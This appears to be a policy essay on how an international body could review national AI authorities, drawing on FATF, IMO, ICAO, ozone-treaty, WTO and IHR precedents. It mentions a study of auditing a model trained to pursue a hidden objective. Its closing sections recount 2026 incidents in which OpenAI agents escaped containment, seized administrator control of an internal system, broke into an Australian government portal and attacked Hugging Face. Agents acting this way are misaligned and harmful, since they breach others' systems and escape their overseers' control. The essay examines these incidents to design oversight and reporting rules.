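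The FATF's evaluators are mostly serving officials. A team usually has five or six, including experts in law, finance and law enforcement, and three reviewers from other countries check its draft report. The country and the FATF's secretariat agree on a timetable at least 18 months before members discuss the report. The country sends its information at least seven months before the team visits. Other members can describe how well the country has cooperated with them. Under an early version of the FATF's procedures for the current round, a member that doesn't supply its share of evaluators may have to pay what they would have cost.

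In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their national risk assessment in the year before the visit. The approaching evaluation seems to have prompted useful work, but often too late for agencies to act on the findings.

Three of the FATF's rules would suit AI well. Evaluators count only laws in force by the end of their visit, so draft bills do not count. They must not uncritically accept the country's own assessment of its risks. The country has to prove that its system works, and if it provides no evidence, the evaluators must conclude that the system is ineffective. Under the same rule, an AI authority that refused to show its test files would receive the lowest rating.

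Earlier rounds of evaluations took ten years on average, according to a FATF handout. The current round, which began in 2024, should take six years, and countries then have three years to correct their faults, according to the FATF (2022) procedures as amended in June 2026. Even a six-year cycle would be far too slow for AI.

### From voluntary to compulsory audits in shipping

Shipping moved to compulsory audits in stages. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has no enforcement powers of its own, according to an IMO presentation, and it first asked flag states to assess themselves. In November 2003 its members agreed to develop a voluntary audit scheme (IMO's *Historic background*). The scheme started in 2006 and became a treaty obligation in January 2016, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*.

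Governments thus had ten years to get used to audits before they had to accept them. The voluntary scheme also spared them embarrassment, because the IMO shared general lessons with all members without naming the audited state, according to training slides from TRACECA, a transport programme linking Europe, the Caucasus and Asia. The IMO reports that auditors have visited 168 states, or 94 percent of its members, since 2016, and that a second cycle with continuous monitoring will begin in July 2027.

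The audits have wide coverage, but they have not brought all ship registries up to the same standard. Detention rates continued to differ widely between flags such as Norway and Cameroon during the audits. An AI treaty could copy the audits' gradual start only if that phase were much shorter, such as a year of trial reviews.

| | Self-report | Peer review (FATF) | Professional audit (ICAO) |
|---|---|---|---|
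| Procedure | Officials answer questions about their own state | Officials from other states study documents, visit and draft a report that members discuss | Trained auditors apply standard questions and collect evidence |
| Main cost | The state's own staff time | Experts from several governments, for a year or more | A permanent programme, with experts on loan from states |
| Publicity | Depends on the treaty | Country reports and a public table of ratings | Scores, with a special warning for immediate dangers |
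| Record of finding faults | Weak, because governments choose what to admit | Found poor enforcement behind good laws | Found weak inspection and enforcement, but states can prepare for known questions |

The FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* lets anyone compare countries, which makes it harder for a government to present poor results as good ones. Publicity also puts pressure on reviewers to be lenient, because their own countries will be reviewed later. This is a reason to mix peer reviewers with permanent staff whose careers do not depend on any of the governments they review.

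### Do good scores predict good results?

ICAO offers some evidence that its audits have improved safety. It calculates that there have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. But aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved over this period, and ICAO acknowledges that other factors contributed. The comparison also does not test whether states with high audit scores have fewer accidents than states with low ones.

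A proper test would compare each state's score with its later accident rate. Rich countries tend to have both better regulators and newer aircraft, so a researcher would have to separate the effects of the two and allow for weather and terrain. Most states have no fatal accidents in a given year, so the researcher would have to combine many years of data, during which the scores would change. It is also unclear which authority's score to use. The two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, but the American authority had approved the faulty design.

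The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers far more data. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by two American organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and New Zealand came 35th with 54. By the end of 2021, New Zealand had reported about 50 COVID-19 deaths, while the United States, with about 65 times as many people, had reported more than 800,000.

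The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in The Lancet in 2022. They estimated infections and the share of infected people who died up to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as age. Neither the index nor the scores from the WHO's external evaluations were meaningfully associated with either measure. Countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. The researchers called their analysis exploratory and could not explain most of the variation in infection rates.

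In 2023, however, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in BMJ Global Health that countries with higher index scores had lower mortality, as measured by age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that nobody recorded as COVID-19. Raw counts of COVID-19 deaths can make well-prepared countries look worse, because these countries often have older populations, who are more likely to die of the disease, and better laboratories, which identify more of the deaths. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, so they had an interest in defending it, but their objection to raw death counts is sound.

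The two studies used different outcomes and adjustments, and neither can show that better preparedness caused fewer deaths. Even if the score does predict mortality on average, the American result is a reason not to rely on a single total, because the same index had placed the United States near the bottom for access to healthcare. The index also measured a country's capacity to act, which political leaders still had to decide to use.

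The FATF's effectiveness ratings have a related limit, because evaluators judge the 11 outcomes without directly measuring how well the financial system is protected from crime. A guest article in AML Intelligence (2022) adds that a higher score does not always mean a lower risk, since a country with a large financial sector has more to protect. Similarly, a good authority in a country with five frontier developers may leave more risk uncontrolled than a poor authority in a country with none. An AI body should base how often it reviews a state mainly on how much frontier development the state hosts, and it should publish separate ratings instead of one total.

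### What reviewers of an AI authority would examine

Legal powers are the easiest part to check, and reviewers could do most of the work from abroad. They would confirm that the statute is in force and that the authority can demand access to a model, stop its release and impose a fine. They would then ask when the authority last used each power. A long period without refusals might mean that developers were careful or that officials were afraid to say no, so reviewers would need to look at individual cases.

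Reviewers can assess staffing by comparing the evaluators available with the models they have to test. They could calculate the average hours worked per evaluation and ask whether a competent team could have done the tests in that time. They should also record how many evaluators leave for the developers they used to supervise.

An authority's independence is hard to judge from an organisation chart. In 2007 an IAEA peer review found that Japan's nuclear regulator was effectively independent of the agency promoting nuclear power, although both belonged to the same ministry. After the Fukushima accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators. Reviewers of an AI authority would learn more from cases in which managers overruled evaluators who had recommended delaying a model. They should interview the evaluators without the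 managers present.

To check the quality of testing, reviewers would ask for some evaluations to be repeated. A second team would use the same model version, tools and settings, and compare its results with those in the original file. Some difference is normal, so the body would have to decide beforehand how much difference to accept.

Reviewers could also plant a fault in a model and see whether the authority's staff find it. In a similar test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not. The trial was small and used only one model, but the result suggests that an authority's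 legal right of access can matter as much as its evaluators' skill.

Visits let reviewers watch an evaluation, inspect the equipment and talk to staff. The main visit can be announced, since a government needs time to arrange clearances and documents. The authority should receive the list of files to be examined only a day or two before the visit, so that it has little time to alter them.

Host states would need a review every year, with extra visits after a serious incident. If six reviewers spent eight weeks on each state, one review would take about one person-year, so ten host states would need the equivalent of ten full-time reviewers. The cost would be modest, but few people are qualified to do the reviews, and many of them would work for the institutes under review.

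### How many test files to read

Suppose 10 percent of an authority's test files are deficient. The authority may have tested an old version of the model, left out a required test or approved a model that failed. If reviewers draw 20 files at random from a large number, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. They therefore have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one deficient file.

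| Share of files that are deficient | Chance that 20 files reveal at least one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

A sample of 20 is therefore likely to expose a careless authority but unlikely to find a single improper favour to a national champion. A clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 14 percent of the files were deficient, a random sample of 20 would still contain no deficient files about one time in 20. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every deficient file they read. If they recognised only half, the 88 percent chance of detection in the first row would fall to 64 percent.

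A frontier AI authority might handle only a few dozen models a year, which makes it easier to check. If it had 30 files and three were deficient, a random sample of 20 would include at least one deficient file 97 percent of the time. Reading all 30, at least in outline, would be better still.

Random samples are fair, but the experiment with factory inspections in Gujarat suggests that targeted checks find more serious offenders. Reviewers should therefore choose some files at random and others because the model caused an incident or the authority approved it unusually fast. They must also choose from a complete list. An authority could omit a model it didn't want reviewed, so the body would compare the list with compute providers' records of large training runs.

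### How much do reviewers need to see?

The reviewers are checking the authority rather than certifying the model, so they do not need a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Local staff can rerun an evaluation on the developer's or authority's secure computers. The reviewers would choose the test questions, watch the staff run them and receive the scores. They would also need a way to confirm that the staff had loaded the right model, such as a digital fingerprint recorded when the authority first tested it.

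The authority could also send the body a digital fingerprint of each test file on the day it makes its decision. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the file's contents, but it would no longer match if somebody later altered the file. This would be an easy way to guard against officials rewriting their records before a review.

Reviewers with security clearance could read the most dangerous test results on the authority's premises and take away only their conclusions. A state might reasonably refuse a reviewer from a rival's intelligence service, but if it could refuse anyone, it would end up with friendly reviewers. The treaty could allow each state a small number of refusals and send further disputes to the body's council.

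ICAO limits what it shares about aviation security because a detailed report could help an attacker. According to its *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*, all member states can see two charts for each audited state on a secure website. One shows how far the state has implemented the critical elements of security oversight, and the other shows how well it complies with the international security standards. An AI body could publish ratings of a national authority's powers, staff, independence and quality of testing, give member states a fuller summary, and leave the technical evidence with the authority.

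Classified thresholds, such as the American one for cyber abilities, are a harder problem. Foreign reviewers could still check that officials had fixed the threshold before the test and applied it to every developer, but they couldn't check whether it was too high. A treaty could deal with this by requiring each authority to run, in every risk category, at least one evaluation whose pass mark all members know.

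## What makes a state comply?

When a review finds that a national authority tests models badly, the international body has to work out whether the government is unable or unwilling to do better. If the government lacks engineers, it needs help, and a fine would leave it less money to hire them. But if it is protecting its developer, it may already have the engineers, so help would change little.

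Some states violate treaties because they cannot comply, and others because they are unwilling to. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. When fishing limits failed, the main violators were often developed states that could have monitored their fleets, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). These states saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while other countries' boats ignored the rules.

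An AI body could often tell whether a state is unable or unwilling to comply by offering help. An authority that lacks evaluators has good reason to accept visiting experts, while one that is shielding a company will find reasons to keep them away from its files. Reviewers could also check whether the failures are selective. If an authority tests foreign models on time but never tests its national champion's, it has the ability to comply. Some governments will be harder to classify because they deliberately underfund the authority.

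### Help or punishment

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known members of what political scientists call the managerial school, assume that states generally try to keep their treaties. They argue that following an agreed rule takes less effort than recalculating the national interest each time, that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that officials feel bound by law. They admit that nobody can prove the assumption with statistics. They think most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Their remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing.

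One of their examples of vague wording is worryingly similar to AI testing. A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned tests of certain missile defence "components". In the 1980s a legal unit in the Pentagon wrote detailed rules on what counted as a component and used them to approve American tests. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but they were classified and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. The classified American threshold for cyber abilities could lead to the same kind of dispute.

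Downs and colleagues represent the enforcement school. They accept that most states comply with most treaties, but doubt that this means much. They imagine a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals and is pleased that it still makes few mistakes, not noticing that it now plays easier music. States similarly choose what to commit to, and many treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway.

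The paper defines a treaty's "depth" as the size of the change it requires. Countries gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs a stronger punishment. In the paper's model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. In general, the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, regardless of how much it harmed anyone else.

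A duty to make developers publish a safety framework would be shallow, because the leading companies already publish one. A duty to hold back a finished model worth billions of dollars would be deep, and even if every state complied with the first duty, we would learn almost nothing about whether they would comply with this one.

The schools also disagree about how well openness works by itself. Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, but one of their own cases suggests otherwise. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 km inside its border, and the United States saw them but did not react. Some observers thought this inaction encouraged the Soviet Union to build another about 700 km inside, at Krasnoyarsk.

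The managerial account probably fits most of the states that would join an AI treaty, since they have little to gain from lax supervision and few people to do the supervising. The enforcement account fits the handful that host leading developers.

### What a place on the grey list costs

The FATF puts pressure on states without ordering sanctions. Three times a year it updates its "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses in their defences against money laundering and have agreed to fix them. The list doesn't restrict transactions, but some banks drop customers in listed countries to save on compliance costs, and investors use the list as a quick guide to risk.

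In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimate that listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. They measured inflows against quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year would lose about $1.9 billion per quarter around the time of listing. Their data cover emerging and developing countries, and a few richer ones, from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose which of 2,842 other variables to control for, such as credit ratings and American interest rates.

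Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in the Inter-American Development Bank paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate a smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million per quarter for the same country. Their figure is lower partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation. Among the earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold summarise, one by Kudrle on 38 tax havens found little systematic effect on bank flows, and one by Collin, Cook and Soramäki found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments.

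The 7.6 percent estimate is best treated as the high end. Listed countries have weak institutions that may deter investors anyway, and periods of grey-listing made up only about 0.7 percent of Kida and Paetzold's observations. When they looked at just one quarter on either side of the announcement, the estimate fell to 4.8 percent. A fall in inflows shows only that listing hurts, and Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not establish whether listing reduces money laundering.

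An AI body could publish a similar list, and investors in data centres might well react to it. But banks react to the grey list partly because their own regulators can punish them for handling dirty money. A hospital that buys an AI service from a badly supervised country usually faces no comparable penalty. The reaction to an AI list would be weaker unless member states created such a penalty, for example by making buyers carry out extra checks.

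### Airlines, tankers and the states that receive them

Aviation authorities impose restrictions directly. The FAA checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards, and it can keep a country's airlines out if its authority does not, as Trager and colleagues note. Airlines that already fly to the United States can usually keep their routes but cannot add new ones. Mexico was under this restriction from May 2021 to September 2023, while American airlines remained free to expand on the same routes. A restriction puts little pressure on a country that has little to lose from it. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015, weeks after Thai Airways had ended its last American route, and did not restore the country's status until 2025.

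The European Union can ban every airline certified by a poorly performing aviation authority. It did this to Indonesia in 2007, but in 2009 it readmitted the national carrier Garuda and three other airlines after they had shown that they were safe. The last Indonesian airlines came off the list in 2018. Readmitting safe airlines individually keeps pressure on the government without punishing a careful company indefinitely for its regulator's faults.

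Ports provide the strongest evidence for enforcement. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to 30 times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed on a different rule, requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Drawing on research by Ronald Mitchell, Downs and colleagues report that compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Inspectors in port could check for the tanks and detain a ship without the right certificate. Each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

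The new rule made violations both easier to find and more expensive, so the managerial school can attribute some of the compliance to better information. An AI treaty could do both. A compute provider or an app store could refuse to run any model without a valid test certificate, much as a port can refuse to let a tanker leave. Ports also inspect ships from countries outside the treaty, which stops owners from escaping the rules by registering their ships there.

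Aviation and port authorities have a selfish reason to act, because they are protecting their own passengers and coasts. A government that blocks a poorly tested model also protects its own people, but it gives up a useful service. Governments would be most tempted to make exceptions for the most capable models.

### The ozone treaty's threats and payments

The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with financial aid. Its members banned imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty, then exports to them, and later imports of products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer members had ten extra years to make their cuts. From 1990, a fund paid their "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. According to Chayes and Chayes, this was the first treaty in which members committed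 to giving significant financial help of that kind.

Downs and colleagues regard the original Montreal Protocol as shallow, citing economists who concluded that it mostly wrote down cuts polluters were already prepared to make. That may be true of the 1987 text, which called for a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals by 2000. But in June 1990 members agreed to eliminate them completely by the same date, and at the same meeting created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Because the protocol used trade measures and payments together, nobody can say how much either would have achieved alone. The order of events is still a useful example for AI, since governments first agreed to something modest, then demanded more once the science was clearer and poorer countries had a reason to stay.

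### What could members withhold from a lax AI state?

Members of an AI treaty could refuse imports that embody AI from uncertified states, refuse to sell those states chips, or reserve certain benefits for states in good standing.

Chips are the easiest of these to withhold, because they have so few suppliers. The "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, which Trager and colleagues describe, is a useful precedent. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree not to make it. Withholding chips would work slowly, though, because the state would keep the chips it already had. If everyone else doubled their stock each year, the state's stock relative to theirs would fall to one-eighth of its starting level after three years. The delay would give the government time to reform before the damage became serious, but it would also let a developer finish several models. Withholding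 chips for long also encourages the target to make its own, as the American controls on sales to China since 2022 have done.

Benefits could include early access to new models for defending computer networks, time on large computers, and help from expert evaluators. Aviation has relied on similar help. According to Trager and colleagues, after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, while France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The audit problem was then resolved without a permanent break in relations.

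Help with evaluation would be cheap by the standards of the industry. If a small authority needed 15 evaluators at $200,000 a year each and $2 million a year of computing time, supporting it would cost $5 million a year, and supporting 20 countries would cost $100 million. Benefits can also serve as a sanction, because a state that relies on them can lose them. This makes model access a delicate choice, since whoever controls it has leverage over every other member. Britain discovered this when the US government asked American developers to withhold their models from British testers.

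### Would an import ban survive a legal challenge?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning imports or treating one member's goods worse than another's. The rules make exceptions for measures that protect life and health, if they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues argue that bans on AI from uncertified states would, on the face of it, qualify for these exceptions. They add that the exceptions "arguably" cover how a product was made as well as the product itself, and that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all.

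The closest precedent is a trade dispute that began when the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, and refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if it was caught with turtle-safe nets. The United States made its rules more flexible, and the revised ban survived a second challenge in 2001.

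An AI ban would therefore be easier to defend if the international body certified every state by the same published criteria, offered negotiations to all of them, and let a careful developer in an uncertified state submit its model for separate testing. An agreed international standard would also help, because WTO rules on technical regulations favour measures that follow one. The ban would be much harder to defend if members excused an ally with the same faults as a state they had banned.

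Governments could also invoke the exception for essential security interests, which Trager and colleagues read broadly. In 2019, however, a panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that a state cannot simply declare that this exception applies. Most trade measures qualify only during a war or another emergency in international relations, and doubts about a foreign regulator would probably not count. The same question applies to chip bans, since the rules also restrict export bans. But a government that loses a case can often prevent a final ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019.

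### Finding the AI in a product

Trager and colleagues propose that importing states require any AI involved in developing a product to have been trained in a certified jurisdiction. They compare this to certified timber, which companies track from the forest to the shop. AI can be harder to trace because the model, unlike the timber in a table, may not be part of the finished product. A car's brake software may contain a few hundred lines that a model wrote and an engineer then edited, and nothing in the car identifies the model. A drug company might use one model to search for a molecule and another to draft its safety report.

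The ozone treaty faced this problem with a much simpler technology. Inspectors could find the banned chemicals in a refrigerator, but manufacturers also used them to clean circuit boards, which left no reliable trace in the finished electronics. The treaty required members to consider restricting products that were made with the chemicals but didn't contain them, and in 1993 they decided this was not feasible.

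A narrower AI ban would be more practical. It could cover access to the model, copies of it, and products that run it, such as an office assistant or a robot. Sellers would have to declare which model their products use, and regulators could fine them for false declarations. Regulators could also check a suspicious product against the model's known behaviour, although a developer can alter that behaviour with further training. The ban would leave out most of the goods that AI helped to design, so the sanction would be smaller than the original proposal suggests. It would also miss models that people download for themselves.

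### When does leniency pay?

The enforcement school's argument can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that other states find out about a breach and respond, L the cost to the state of losing access to chips, markets and other benefits, and G its gain from leniency. A state that cares only about these consequences complies when:

p × L > G

Suppose a small host state gains $0.2 billion in investment by letting a company skip a test, and losing access would cost it $2 billion. It complies if the chance of a response is above 10 percent. A large host state might gain $20 billion by helping its national champion reach the market first, and lose $30 billion to sanctions. It complies only if the chance is above 67 percent. These amounts are invented, but two of the probabilities in the table, 18 percent and 88 percent, come from the earlier example of reviewers reading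 20 test files. The first applies if 1 percent of files contain breaches, and the second if 10 percent do.

| Case | G ($ billion) | L ($ billion) | p | p × L ($ billion) | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state, almost no checks | 0.2 | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | No |
| Small state, rare breaches | 0.2 | 2 | 18% | 0.36 | Yes |
| Large state, rare breaches | 20 | 30 | 18% | 5.4 | No |
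| Large state, frequent breaches | 20 | 30 | 88% | 26.4 | Yes |
| Large state, frequent breaches, but others respond only half the time | 20 | 30 | 44% | 13.2 | No |
| Large state that makes its own chips | 20 | 10 | 100% | 10 | No |

The same review that deters a small state from doing an occasional favour does not deter a large state. Better detection helps only up to a point, because the chance of being caught cannot exceed 100 percent. Once a state gains more from a violation than it would lose if caught, members have to increase the loss or reduce the gain. They could reduce the gain by delaying sales of the untested model in their own markets, so that skipping the test no longer gets it to customers sooner.

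The fifth row is probably the most realistic for a large state, because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Downs and colleagues see a further difficulty in trade agreements, where leaders expect to want an exception themselves one day and so keep the penalties low enough to bear. Governments with promising developers of their own might do the same in an AI treaty. The default sanctions that Trager and colleagues propose are one way to address this.

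The inequality leaves out a good deal. A government may comply because its courts or officials insist on it, as the managerial school expects. The inequality is also not useful for understanding a state that wants to comply but cannot. A larger L only adds to the damage for that state, while money and training might solve the problem.

### Who bears the sanctions, and what do they change?

Chayes and Chayes object that sanctions work mainly against weak countries and that only major powers can impose them alone, which makes them "deeply suspect" as a way to enforce treaties. Grey-listing gives their objection some support. In February 2021 the list included Burkina Faso, Cambodia, Uganda and Yemen, and Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Under an AI treaty, a state with one rented data centre could lose its chips over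 a breach that would go unpunished in a state with five frontier developers.

One way to reduce favouritism is to make penalties automatic. The WTO moved in this direction in 1995. Under the previous system, the accused state could block retaliation, and members authorised it only once. Now retaliation goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. But a right to retaliate is of little use to a small country. In 2007, WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year in a dispute over online gambling, which remained unresolved more than a decade later. Collective sanctions would give a small state's complaint more weight if the larger members took part.

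A better approach is to match the penalty to the danger. States without frontier developers or large data centres could lose some benefits for poor supervision, but keep ordinary access to AI products. The body would offer a state help first, and restrict its access to chips only if it refused the help or failed to use it. The harshest measures would then fall on the states whose failures matter most, though these states are also the best able to resist.

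Sanctions can also produce compliance that exists only on paper. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that grey-listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial reform while they bear real economic costs. A government that wants to leave the list quickly can pass a law in weeks, but building a competent authority takes years. An AI body could make superficial reform less attractive by restoring access only after reviewers had repeated some of the authority's tests and found its results sound.

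Restoring access in stages would also help. Some chip sales could resume once the authority had hired its evaluators, and the rest after it had handled real cases. The body would also have to make sure that companies and banks noticed the improvement. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40 to 70 percent of lost inflows return after a country leaves the grey list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government that expects to recover only half of what it lost has less reason to reform thoroughly.

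## How would a warning reach other states?

Reviews and sanctions take months or years. But if a model escapes its developer's control and starts breaking into other organisations' computers, foreign governments need to know within days, while they can still protect their own computers. Treaties on disease and nuclear accidents already require such warnings, and two incidents in 2026 help show what a similar duty could have achieved for AI.

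### Three days to report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind 196 parties, including nearly every state. Each must name a national focal point, an office that sends and receives official warnings at any hour. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* lists naming a focal point and reporting events among states' main duties.

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives a government 48 hours to assess an urgent event. If the event could become an international emergency, its national focal point has another 24 hours to notify the WHO. Officials decide by asking whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes. A few diseases, such as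 smallpox and SARS, always require notification because even a single case is alarming.

The WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. It asks the state concerned to verify a report, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses the WHO's help and the danger is great enough, the WHO can tell other states what it knows.

WHO learned of COVID-19 from these unofficial sources before it received official notification. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked, and by the next day WHO staff had found the news online. On 1 January they asked China to verify it, and Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January.

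An independent panel chaired by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, which investigated for the WHO's members, reported in 2021 that the notification and alarm procedures were much too slow. The COVID-19 outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020, when the WHO's expert committee first met, but the WHO declared one only on 30 January. Many governments then waited through February, which the panel called a lost month. Declaring the emergency at the first meeting would therefore have gained about a week, much less than the roughly four weeks those governments lost after the declaration.

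The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Member states began considering amendments in January 2022 and negotiated a separate pandemic treaty at the same time (Berman 2024). The amendments they adopted in 2024 created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to have a "National IHR Authority" to coordinate the rules at home (Council of the European Union). According to the WHO, the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in states that rejected them, such as the United States. The amendments kept the old deadlines and gave the WHO neither of the powers the panel wanted.

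### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention on early notification, which entered into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

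The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state that has a nuclear accident to "forthwith notify" the countries the accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA, but sets no deadline in hours. It covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites and transport. The duty applies only if the release could matter for another country's radiological safety, and the state that has the accident makes that judgement first.

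In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has its Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The levels were too low to harm people elsewhere in Europe, so it is unclear whether anyone broke the convention. Other states could detect the radiation without a report from Russia, but a model can break into a computer without the computer's owner noticing, so an AI treaty would depend much more on what developers report.

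### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. It broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance system, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament to trace what happened next.

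OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in only on 19 September.

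OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The news then took nine days to reach the country's AI safety officials. A duty to report within 24 hours of noticing the break-in, on 12 August, would have saved 28 days. A national focal point would probably have saved most of the final nine, since the email would have gone to people whose job was to pass it on. Neither would have helped OpenAI find the break-in sooner, because that required better monitoring.

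Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without the email.

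A briefing for the minister described the incident as having low impact and no regulatory implications. The damage was indeed small, so a reporting rule based only on harm could have missed one of the clearest examples so far of a model breaking into a foreign government's system.

### Hugging Face and the earlier alerts

The attack on Hugging Face began about three weeks after the Medicare break-in. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier signs of trouble. By 26 May a team at the company had seen an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using a shared internal system to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of that system, so they rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

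OpenAI's agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's staff traced the attack to the company's own agents on 20 July, after another alert, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

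Suppose a treaty had given the developer 24 hours to report to its national authority, and the authority 48 hours to assess the report and another 24 hours to warn other states. The table applies this four-day limit to both incidents.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | Latest date for a warning abroad | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents were using an internal system to communicate and move through the network | 1 July | The test continued |
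| 5 July: agents had administrator-level control of that system | 9 July | OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July |
| 20 July: its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 24 July | OpenAI told the public on 21 July |
| 12 August: an agent had broken into the Medicare portal | 16 August | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September |

The duty would have made no difference on 20 July, because OpenAI published faster than the rule required. A report about the events of 5 July might have prevented the attack. It would have reached the American authority by 6 July, a day before the tests resumed, and officials could have asked for a longer pause. But they would have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's own managers missed. The company says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages.

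An authority could also have helped by comparing the two companies' evidence. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, which they mentioned when OpenAI contacted them on 20 July. If they already had the name on 16 July and had sent it to an authority, officials might have identified the source four days earlier. During those four days, on 19 July, agents gained extensive control of some of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

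### What should developers and states have to report?

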